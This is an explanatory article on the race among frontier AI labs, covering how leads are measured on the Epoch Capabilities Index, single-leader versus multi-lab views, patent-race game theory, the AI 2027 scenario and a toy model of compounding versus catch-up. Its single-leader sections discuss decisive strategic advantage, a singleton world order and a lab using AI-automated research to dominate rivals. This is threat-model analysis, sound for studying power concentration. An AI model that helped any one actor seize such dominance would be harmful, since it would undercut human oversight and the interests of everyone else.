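# Competition among frontier AI labs: single-leader and multi-lab race models and what they predict about release timing

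## What frontier labs compete over and how a lead is measured

A frontier AI lab is a company whose best model is at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. In late 2026, the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly meet this definition, while xAI, Meta and a group of Chinese developers are some months behind. All of them train general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, and sell similar products to overlapping customers, so each has to consider the others when choosing its release dates.

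People disagree about how competition among frontier labs works. In the single-leader model, one lab's advantage grows until rivals no longer constrain what it does or when it releases models. In the multi-lab model, several labs stay close, the lead can pass from one to another, and release dates depend partly on what rivals do.

### The labs

OpenAI opened the consumer market with ChatGPT and looked unstoppable until the fall of 2025, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*. By the following spring, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had overtaken it in revenue from businesses after a coding tool went viral. Google DeepMind, which is funded by its parent company Alphabet, trailed the other two for much of 2026. In October it released Gemini 4, which Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called the closest Google had come to the frontier since February.

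xAI, Elon Musk's company, makes the Grok models, and Meta makes a family called Muse. Both were about six months behind the best public model in August 2026, by the measure explained below. The main Chinese developers are Moonshot (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek and Z.ai (GLM), and much of what they release is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run the trained model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that from 2023 to early 2026 Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The commercial distance is larger. In Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the six leading Chinese firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

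### What they compete for

Frontier labs compete most visibly for customers. Axios reported in April that Anthropic had reached $30 billion in annualized revenue, its target for the end of 2026, eight months early, while OpenAI had missed its internal targets for users and revenue. Several enterprise leaders told Axios that IT teams avoid long commitments to any one model so that they can switch when the rankings change. A lab with a better model can therefore win business quickly, and presumably lose it just as quickly when a rival overtakes it.

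Investors watch the same rankings. *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, in the Hindustan Times, treated a model launch as a boost for the company's coming stock market debut. Much of the money goes on chips. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in 2023. That spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. The labs also recruit from the same limited pool of researchers.

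Being first to automate AI research is a different sort of prize, because a lab whose models do much of its research could improve its next models faster, and those could speed up the research again. The best public evidence on how far this has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to staff, data on training and computing, and results from unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI tools probably account for about 80% of the speedup. METR's range for the speedup is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have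 to take much of the assessment on trust.

### From training to release

In training, a model learns first from a very large body of text and then from practice on tasks, often with rewards for success. Once it works well enough, the lab's staff can start using it, for instance to write code for the next model. Testing overlaps with this internal use. OpenAI used its own evaluations and those of outside experts to test how well GPT-6 Astra could turn known software flaws into working attacks, at first without the finished product's safeguards. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic had the AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR examine Claude Fable 5.2 before release.

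The next stage is limited access, which may last days or continue indefinitely. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on September 30, 2026 and to the public on October 13, according to Mantell and Stewart. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. In November, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5.2 is for general release, while Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards and is limited to organizations that pass a verification program. The last stage is general release, which opens a model to ordinary subscribers and to developers who pay by use.

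A model has several dates, and which one matters depends on the question. Market share depends mostly on the general release date, which is also when rivals can freely query the model and study its answers. The effect on a lab's own research depends on when its staff first got access, which outsiders rarely learn. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of November 9 for Fable 5.2. At some point between those dates, Anthropic had a working model that the public did not, and a lab's best internal model may be well ahead of anything on sale.

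Which of two models launched first can depend on whether launches are dated by general availability or by first access. TecAdmin dates Gemini 4 Carbon to November 10, a day after Fable 5.2, which makes Anthropic first by general availability. But Google was first to give access, because it had already offered Carbon to cyber defenders, as Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) described. Hindustan Times presented Fable 5.2 as Anthropic's response to Carbon.

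### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Measuring one lab's lead over another requires a common scale. A single benchmark (a fixed set of scored test tasks) can serve as one only briefly, because the best models soon score near 100% and their scores no longer show which is better. Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to stay useful for longer than any one test. It now combines more than fifty benchmarks, according to the website Globaia.

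Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles one that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model *m* gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark *b* gets two: a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is then

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model whose capability improves from 140 to 150 should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

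Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by finding the values that together best reproduced 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were not tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. The current version of the index uses the same principle but produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch AI publishes the average with a 90% interval. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get a rating. The calculation makes no assumptions about a model's release date, its developer or the computing power behind it.

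Benchmark scores only show how models compare with each other, so shifting or stretching the whole scale would not change any predicted benchmark score. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. A score of 150 means only "as capable as GPT-5". Epoch AI intends a ten-point difference to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

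The table lists each lab's highest-rated model in the data Epoch AI retrieved on September 1, 2026. The last column, calculated from the same data, gives the time between the first release by any lab to reach that score and the release of the listed model.

| Lab | Model | Released in 2026 | ECI | 90% interval | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | none |
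| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | none |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July 16 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 | 4 months |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13 | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 | 5 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | August 2 | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 | 5 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | August 12 | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | August 13 | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 | 6 months |
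| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | August 5 | 155.2 | 153.4–157.8 | 6 months |

Small gaps in score are weak evidence of a lead. Anthropic is 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI here, but their intervals overlap almost entirely. Existing scores also change over time, because each new result changes the fit for every model. When Lee first broke down GPT-6 Astra's score in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, the model had 166 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1. By October 23, GPT-6 Astra had 169 and Fable 5.1 had 166.

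Lee's breakdown suggests that a single number can't capture capability. Astra led in mathematics with 170 but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. A lab that cares mainly about automating its own research might reasonably count that as being behind. Rankings also depend on a model's effort setting, which controls how much reasoning it does before answering. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5.2 led a rival index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in late November when run at maximum effort, but the top models tied at 62 one setting lower.

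Developers can also train with particular benchmarks in mind. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind than their scores indicate. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard for an employee. The ECI is probably the best single measure of public models, but a lead of one or two points on it is close to a tie.

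### From points to months

For release timing, a lead in months is more useful than a lead in points. It can be estimated by finding when the frontier passed the follower's current score, as in the table, or by dividing the score gap by the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues used the second method in late 2025 on an earlier version of the scale. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other and the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so the leading labs were probably a few months apart.

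Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by about 15 points a year on today's scale since April 2024, or 1.25 points a month. In late October, Gemini 4 Argon had 166 points and the two leading models had 169. At 1.25 points a month, that three-point lead equals 2.4 months of progress. If the pace doubled to 2.5 points a month, the same lead would equal only 1.2 months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the median leading model since early 2024 has stayed on top for about seven weeks.

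METR's findings make a doubled pace plausible, though METR studied one company and included unreleased models, so the public frontier may not have sped up as much. The effect on the lag depends heavily on which lab speeds up. The lag is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, so it equals the lead divided by the follower's pace. If both labs double their pace, the lag for a three-point lead falls from 2.4 months to 1.2. If only the leader does, the lag is still 2.4 months, but after a year at those rates the gap has grown from three points to 18.

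### Some terms from game theory

Formal models of the race use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A **payoff** is what an outcome is worth to a player. For a lab, it might include revenue and prestige, minus the expected loss from an accident. An **equilibrium** is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

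Suppose two labs each have a finished model and can launch it this week or next. Launching alone is worth 3 to a lab this week and 2 next week, and if both launch in the same week, they split the attention and get 1 each. (The numbers are invented.) Launching together is not an equilibrium, since either lab would gain by moving to the empty week. There are two equilibria, one with each lab going first, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one will occur.

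The order of moves can settle which lab launches this week. If one lab can commit to a date before the other chooses, it launches this week and gets 3, and the other does best to wait and gets 2. Game theorists call the player who commits first the **leader** and the one who responds the **follower**. In writing about AI, the leader is usually the lab with the best model, and the followers are the labs behind it. A lab with a weaker model can still be the leader in the game-theory sense if it launches first and leaves the stronger lab to respond.

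## The view that one lab will pull ahead

People who expect a single leader mostly accept that the frontier labs are closely matched today. They argue that as AI takes over more of the work of building AI, even a small lead will give a lab better research tools than its rivals have. The lab can then use those tools to extend its lead.

### How a lead could feed itself

The argument depends above all on AI that speeds up AI research. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, call this the intelligence feedback loop. Models now do much of the programming that research requires, so a lab with a better internal model than its competitors makes faster progress on the next one. As long as further progress doesn't get harder too quickly, the leader's advantage grows with every new model, and in the extreme case the first lab whose model can improve itself without human help ends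 up with a monopoly. Korinek and Vipra present this as a risk, not a forecast, and they describe the current market as fiercely competitive. METR's finding that Anthropic now improves its models at about twice its earlier pace suggests that the loop is running at one lab, but a leader will pull ahead only if the loop runs faster there than at other labs.

A follower that always reaches the leader's level exactly three months later can still fall further behind in capability. The gap can grow when measured in months of ordinary progress, meaning progress at the speed of research before AI helped with it.

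| Speed of research at the leader | Follower's lag on the calendar | Ordinary progress the follower lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3 months | 3 months |
| 3× | 3 months | 9 months |
| 10× | 3 months | 30 months |

At triple speed, the leader does nine months' worth of ordinary research in three months, and a follower three months behind hasn't done any of it yet. The follower speeds up too, but always three months later, so its lag stays the same. The frontier has risen by about 1.25 points a month on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a three-month lag would be a gap of roughly 4 points at ordinary speed, 11 at triple speed and 38 at ten times the speed. The last gap is almost twice the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. A customer would hardly think of two labs 38 points apart as competitors, although one is only three months behind the other.

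Revenue could also widen a lead, but more slowly. A lab with the best model sells more, buys more chips with the money and trains a better model on them. Its cost per customer also falls as it grows, because training a frontier model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap. Korinek and Vipra point out that training costs are rising so fast that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. But the market is also growing, and they leave open whether it or training costs will grow faster.

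Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives some evidence that computing power is concentrating. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be adding it faster than the AI industry as a whole, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on it in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Because two companies are doing this, it supports the idea of a small group of leaders rather than a single one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that if the revenue from AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can) is more than double the cost of training it, two projects can split the revenue and both still cover their costs.

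Users are another possible source of advantage. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes a loop in which people's prompts and corrections help a lab improve its model, which attracts more people. In this account, the most useful data comes from unusual requests that developers couldn't have anticipated. The paper also predicts that switching will become harder once AI agents have learned their users' habits and preferences. Korinek and Vipra give the data loop less weight because user data isn't the main source of improvement in these models. They also argue that if each batch of data helps less than the one before, a lab with few users gains more from new data than the leader does. On switching, the IT teams in Axios' reporting were avoiding long commitments so that they could change models.

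Researchers may gather at the leading lab because they need chips to do frontier work and want colleagues who do it too. Korinek and Vipra note that labs use access to computing power to recruit. A newcomer often has to hire people away from the leaders and pay them extra to move. This makes entry expensive, but it is a weaker argument for a single leader, since every researcher who moves takes knowledge to a rival.

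*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, examines whether the slower feedback loops would be enough for a leader to pull ahead if AI never took over AI research. It models a leader and a follower and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their hardware. Better AI encourages wider use, experience from use improves the AI, and the economic gains pay for more hardware. The spread of knowledge to the follower and the time it takes to invest counteract these loops. Since nobody knows how strong these forces will be, Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions.

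In some simulations the early lead faded, but in the others the feedback passed a threshold and even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance, sometimes without self-improving AI. Sytsma also found that a follower benefits much more from acting early, while the gap is small. However, the players in this model are economic blocs, and Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human labor. Knowledge probably spreads faster between companies that hire from each other than between rival blocs, so a lab would need stronger feedback to pull away from its competitors.

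### How AI 2027 modeled the leader

AI 2027 is the best-known detailed account of a lab pulling ahead. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published the scenario in April 2025. They invented a company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and imagined its competitors as three to nine months behind. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, starts about six months behind.

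The scenario tracks OpenBrain's speed with a research multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that in one month the company makes as much progress on algorithms as it would in three months without AI.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best model | Research multiplier | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Agent-1, after rivals match its predecessor |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | No release |
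| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | No release |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | A weaker version, Agent-3-mini, in July |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | No new release |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | No release |

In July 2027, the trailing American labs are about six months behind, releasing models close to what OpenBrain had in January. DeepCent is closer, partly because it stole Agent-2. In August it is two months behind, with a multiplier of 10, which OpenBrain had in June. OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 to 25 over those two months, so DeepCent is missing 20 to 50 months of ordinary progress on algorithms. In September DeepCent is still two months behind, but the gap in progress has grown again because OpenBrain's multiplier has reached 50.

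These multipliers overstate how much faster overall capability would improve. Kokotajlo and his colleagues assumed that about half of normal AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, which AI research doesn't speed up. With a research multiplier of 10, overall progress would therefore be only about five times as fast. A follower three months behind would lack about 15 months of ordinary overall progress instead of 30, which is still a large gap.

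AI 2027 gives several reasons to expect gaps to widen. OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself, so only its own research benefits from them. It also has more chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the two or three largest companies would have a 15–20% share of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027, up from 5–10%, and that the leading company's supply would grow fortyfold. In the scenario, OpenBrain has 20% and DeepCent has 10%. The trailing labs lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but the President already supports it, and officials draw up a plan to seize the other companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share to 50%.

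Some readers thought the starting point was wrong. One objected that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were too close for the race to be described as a front-runner with every competitor three or more months behind. This reader expected the trailing labs to keep benefiting from the leader's progress, because employees change companies, researchers talk at parties, labs publish results and spies steal secrets. The reader added that OpenAI had once been clearly in front and had already lost its lead for these reasons.

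The scenario's team replied that its war games, in which people play out the race in different roles, did include separate companies. The team conceded that the race had come to look closer over the previous six months than it had realized, which counted against this part of the scenario. But it still considered a single leader a reasonable guess, because the closeness might be due to OpenAI faltering, and regression to the mean would then restore a lead of a couple of months within a few years. Another reader expected a great variety of competing models. Kokotajlo answered that returns to scale in AI are strong and that winner-take-all dynamics would intensify once AI began to speed up research.

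The regression argument works only if the leading lab is normally a couple of months ahead. GPT-4's year at the top could suggest that it is, but the median leading model since then has stayed on top for seven weeks, which suggests otherwise. The argument about scale is stronger because it doesn't require a large initial lead. It requires the advantages of scale to grow faster than the benefits followers get from the leader's work, and a close race in 2025 or 2026 doesn't rule that out.

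### Decisive strategic advantage

A large gap in capability may not last. Kokotajlo and his colleagues noted that faster research also reaches its limits sooner. If human researchers would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, AI working at 100 times their speed would run out in 18 to 37 days. A follower three months behind would reach the same limit three months later, closing the gap. To win permanently, the leader has to use its advantage before then.

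Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave this idea its standard name, a decisive strategic advantage, defined as a project's lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The book asks whether the front-runner in a race to build superintelligence would get such an advantage. A project that reached superintelligence months before the next one might have enough time to stop its rivals, and could then establish a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. Whether the lead is long enough depends on how quickly AI becomes powerful. A three-month lead is worthless if that takes decades, but it may be decisive if the last steps take weeks.

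Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could get far ahead of the others without a sudden jump in technology. This answers the usual objection to the single-leader view, which is that technology rarely jumps. A soft takeoff here means something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, so 30 years of industrial development would take between four months and three years. A country with the factories and weapons of 1900 would have had an enormous advantage over one with those of 1870, and in a soft takeoff an ordinary commercial lead could be equivalent to that 30-year gap.

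That comparison shows how valuable a short lead could be, but not that anyone would keep one. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo called one of the essay's key arguments importantly flawed. The review restates the argument in a stronger form, explains its flaws and revises his overall view. AI 2027 nevertheless reaches a similar conclusion, stating in its summary that the leading country will by default gain a decisive technological and military advantage.

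Forethought considers the danger serious but not inevitable. Governments could supervise how the leader trains and uses its models, or require it to sell cheap access to models close to its best. They could also make it sell rivals the trained parameters of any model that took a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. Such measures would directly limit the lead, so the single-leader model is partly a prediction about politics. It depends on governments letting the leader keep its advantage, or even helping it, as they do in AI 2027.

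### Races in which the follower gives up

Nothing so far explains why rivals would stop trying. Economists studied that question in the 1980s with models of patent races, in which several firms spend money on research and only the first to finish gets the patent.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one lab needs four more months of work to win a prize worth 10, and another needs five. Working at normal speed costs a lab 1 a month, and working at double speed costs 3 a month. If the follower doubles its speed, the leader can see this and do the same, finishing in two months at a cost of 6 and still gaining 4. The follower would spend money and win nothing. Knowing this, it drops out at the start, so a one-month lead is enough to end the competition. The leader can then work at normal speed, spend only 4 and keep 6.

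Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, showed that under some conditions an arbitrarily small head start can make a rival drop out. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, studied two players who take turns moving toward a finishing line and found that one of them gives up, often leaving the other to proceed as if it were alone. Harris and Vickers (1987) added chance in *Racing with Uncertainty* and found that the follower keeps going. Both players try hardest when they are level, but once one is ahead, it puts in more effort than the follower, so its lead still tends to grow.

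The single-leader model uses feedback loops to explain why the leader speeds up. Patent-race models are a useful addition because they explain why its rivals might slow down, why investors might abandon them, and why the leader could then relax. If a lab expects that the first lab to automate AI research will take nearly everything, it has little reason to spend tens of billions of dollars on coming second.

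But Fudenberg and colleagues found that this result fails when the follower can leapfrog, meaning that it can get ahead before the leader can respond. This can happen when progress is hidden. In the example, if the follower sprints for two months before the leader notices, the follower has one month of work left at normal speed and the leader has two. Leapfrogging can also happen when a race has several stages with uncertain results, because a lucky breakthrough can put the follower in front. Even without leapfrogging, a follower may stay in the race if it has lower costs or wants the prize more, and it has no reason to drop out if coming second pays well.

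Several of these conditions hold among frontier labs. They hide their best internal models from each other, no one can reliably predict the next big improvement in training, and a lab with the second-best model can still earn billions of dollars. Alphabet could also fund Google DeepMind for years without it winning the race. The discouragement result therefore seems to fit the race in 2026 poorly. It would fit better if progress came to depend predictably on computing power, which rivals can partly observe, and if labs became convinced that there was only one prize.

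### What the view predicts about releases

A leader that released its best model would give away part of its lead. *Parker Whitfill's Quick takes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a scenario in which OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7 and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A fast follower could then buy access to GPT-8 and use it to build GPT-9, taking the lead without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. Whitfill doubts that OpenAI could stop this, legally or technically.

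People who replied to Whitfill thought the leader would avoid the situation. It could keep its best models for its own research and sell weaker general models, narrow models for particular jobs, or finished products made by AI. It could also limit how much outsiders use a model, which would make it hard for them to run thousands of AI researchers, since that takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI already hides the full reasoning of its models so that competitors can't train on it. None of these defenses would work if a competitor stole the models.

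The feedback loops give a lab conflicting incentives about release. AI can speed up a lab's research without any customers, but revenue and user data come only from models that people can use. A lab that relied mainly on revenue and user data would want to release early and widely, and Choi and his co-authors treat both as reasons to launch before rivals. Holding a model back makes sense once faster research is worth more to the leader than the sales it gives up. The trade-off also changes as models improve, because chips that are serving customers can't also run AI researchers.

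A leading lab can release a weaker model to win customers while using its best model for research. In AI 2027, OpenBrain launches Agent-3-mini four months after building Agent-3. The smaller model is less capable but ten times cheaper to run, and it is still far better than anything else on the market. OpenBrain continues to use the full Agent-3 to develop its successor.

The single-leader model therefore predicts that the leading lab will wait longer between first using a model internally and releasing it, and that the public will increasingly get a weaker model than the lab uses itself. The leader should choose its release dates mainly for its own reasons, such as when it needs money, when testing is finished or what the government wants. It should not change those dates when a rival launches a model well below its own public one. Trailing labs have less to protect and need the revenue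 more, so they should release their best models soon after finishing them.

Even in AI 2027, competition affects when OpenBrain releases models to the public. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 after competitors match its previous public model, and it launches Agent-3-mini in response to the trailing labs' releases in July 2027. Both times, it keeps the model it uses for research to itself. A lab that launches a model a few days after a rival could therefore still be the single leader, if it had a much better model in reserve. If the leader sells only its second-best model, a follower that sells its best could even top the public rankings while being far behind.

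## The view that several labs will stay close

People who expect several labs to stay close think that rivals usually match a hidden lead on their own within months. They can accept that better models speed up research, but they expect followers to gain more by learning from the leader and drawing on the same people, money and ideas.

### What the labs share

Frontier labs start from much the same knowledge. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), an essay on the legal and security site Lawfare, gives this as one example of how easily AI knowledge leaks. Knowledge also spreads when researchers change jobs or talk to friends at other labs.

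The labs also have similar access to money. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the bigger concern would be a single lab becoming dominant. Amazon backed Anthropic early but expanded its customers' access to OpenAI's models in April 2026. Backers who support several labs help keep more than one in the race.

Labs with similar budgets can buy similar numbers of chips, and chips may matter more than secret methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that training compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier, while company-specific effects explain 14–18% of the differences among models overall. However, the compute used to train frontier models grew about 5,000-fold over the period studied, so the frontier result may mostly explain why new models beat old ones. It is weaker evidence about why two labs' models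 differ in the same month. The importance of compute would also favor a single leader if one lab came to own far more chips than the others.

Followers benefit just from knowing that something is possible. Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes in 1954, and five more runners did it within about two years. A lab doesn't have enough people and chips to pursue every research direction at full scale. Once a rival shows that one direction works, the lab can move people and chips to it.

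The standard example in AI is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 as its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about how it worked. Arbel and Tokson argue that the release still showed that the approach could scale, which had been the main open question, and that competitors redirected their efforts toward it. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. But every major lab was already publishing related research by mid-2024, so some of them would probably have developed reasoning models without o1.

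### Gaps that open and then close

In the research firm SemiAnalysis's version of this view, leads are real but temporary. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling from 2022, reasoning from 2024 and agents from 2025. Each era starts when one lab's research puts it ahead. Other labs then work out what it did, reproduce it and close the gap, until another advance starts the cycle again.

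Cloutier and colleagues compared open-weight models with closed ones, using different tests for each era. Early in the first era, the leading open model scored 35.8 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo. At the start of the reasoning era, the gap was 12.1 points. In each era, open models have taken about half as long to match the first closed model as they did in the era before. Cloutier and colleagues chose the era boundaries in hindsight to coincide with breakthroughs, which guarantees that each era starts with a jump, so the closing of the gaps is better evidence than the jumps are.

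The eras also help explain why the lead changes hands, since a lab that only copies others can catch up but can't pass them. OpenAI and Google alternated in the lead during the reasoning era while Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, which made Anthropic the leader when agents became the main use of the technology. A lab that trails on current tests can therefore already be ahead in whatever matters next.

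*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) covers a wider group of developers, using data from LM Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models answered better. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth shrank by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. Some of this narrowing could come from voters struggling to tell very strong models apart, and a crowded top fifty doesn't rule out a clear leader.

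Raman and colleagues also found that developers improve most where they are furthest behind. For every extra 10 points a developer trailed its best rival in a category such as coding or math, its next release improved by about 5 points more in that category. They attribute this to diminishing returns, since a lab that is weak at something still has easier improvements to make there. Developers still kept some of their strengths, so labs can be close overall without selling interchangeable models.

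Arbel and Tokson make a stronger claim, that a leader's progress helps its followers advance, unlike in a footrace, because it gives them more to learn from. Their essay is about the United States and China, and they acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, huge investment and manufacturing skills that are hard to pass on, whereas AI advances spread through papers, paid access to models and hiring.

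Arbel and Tokson also dispute the argument that self-improving AI would make a lead permanent. They argue that a lasting lead would require exponential growth, but returns to research usually diminish, and chips and electricity will eventually limit progress. Competitors would then catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves. This is plausible in the long run, but a leader could still use its advantage before research reaches those limits. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has about doubled suggests that returns to research at Anthropic are not yet diminishing fast enough to cancel the help from AI.

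### Why a trailing lab might try harder

A lab that is behind may have more reason than the leader to put effort into a new model. Suppose the leader earns 10 a month from the best model on the market, and a new model would earn 12 and make the old one worthless. The leader would gain only 2 by building the new model, because it would lose the 10 it already earns. A lab with no sales would gain the full 12.

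The argument comes from Arrow's *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which compared a secure monopolist with an inventor in a competitive industry. The economist Jean Tirole later called it the **replacement effect** because the monopolist's new profit partly replaces its old one (Gilbert, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, 2006).

No frontier lab is a secure monopolist, though. Arrow treated a temporary monopoly as closer to competition when new inventors can break it, and a lab that tops the rankings for seven weeks is in that position. Such a lab can't count on keeping its 10 a month if it doesn't release a better model.

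The threat of losing sales can reverse the result. Suppose now that the old model would keep some customers after the new one appeared. If a rival launched the new model, competition would push prices down, and the rival would earn 6 and the incumbent 3. If the incumbent launched it first, it would have the whole market and earn 12. Being first is worth 9 to the incumbent and only 6 to the rival.

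Gilbert and Newbery made this case for the incumbent in 1982. According to *Sequential innovation, patent policy, and the dynamics of the replacement effect*, Reinganum showed a year later that when research is uncertain, this motive can outweigh the replacement effect only if the old technology can still compete with the invention. The replacement effect should therefore matter most for breakthroughs that make existing models obsolete, such as those that start a new era.

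Arrow also analyzed cheaper ways to make an existing product, while labs mostly compete by making better products. *Product Innovation Incentives* found that a monopolist can have more to gain than a competitor when the new product is of higher quality and the old one stays on sale. AI companies often sell older and newer models side by side. So the replacement effect is a reason to expect bold attempts from labs with little to lose, such as xAI or DeepSeek, but it doesn't show that they will succeed. It applies less to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have large businesses to protect.

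### A model that covers both views

A small model makes the disagreement with the single-leader view more precise. It is an illustration devised for this comparison, and its rates are not estimates. The leader's capability is A, the follower's is B, and the gap between them is G = A − B. Each month, each lab's capability grows by a fixed amount, a, plus k times its current capability. The **compounding rate**, k, measures how strongly present capability speeds up further research. The follower also closes a share of the gap each month, the **catch-up rate**, c, by learning from the leader.

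dA/dt = a + kA

dB/dt = a + kB + cG

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

dG/dt = (k − c)G

The fixed amount a cancels out because both labs get it. The gap grows if k is larger than c and shrinks if c is larger than k.

| Compounding rate k | Catch-up rate c | What happens to the gap | A 4-point gap after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | Halves every 4.6 months | 0.7 points |
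| 0.30 | 0.20 | Doubles every 6.9 months | 13.3 points |

People who expect several labs to stay close think c will remain larger than k, while people who expect a single leader think automated research will raise k above c. The two groups could disagree about this even if they agreed about today's rankings.

A lasting lead can fit the multi-lab view as long as it stays small. Suppose k is 0.10 and c is 0.25, but the leader has more chips and so makes 0.3 points more fixed progress each month. The gap then settles at 2 points, because at that distance the follower gains 0.5 points a month from copying, which matches the 0.3 the leader gains from its extra chips plus the 0.2 it gains from its higher capability. If a breakthrough then gives the leader another 6 points, the gap follows a small version of the SemiAnalysis cycle, jumping to 8 points, falling to 5 after 4.6 months and continuing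 back toward 2.

A follower can also fall further behind in points while it gets closer in months. If k is 0.30, c is 0.20 and the follower starts three months behind, the gap in points would more than triple within a year. Yet the follower would end the year less than a week behind, because the leader would by then be progressing about 37 times as fast as at the start. Rivals might therefore match each launch sooner and sooner, even as the leader pulled further ahead in capability. The 37-fold increase in speed also shows how extreme a compounding rate of 0.30 would be if it lasted.

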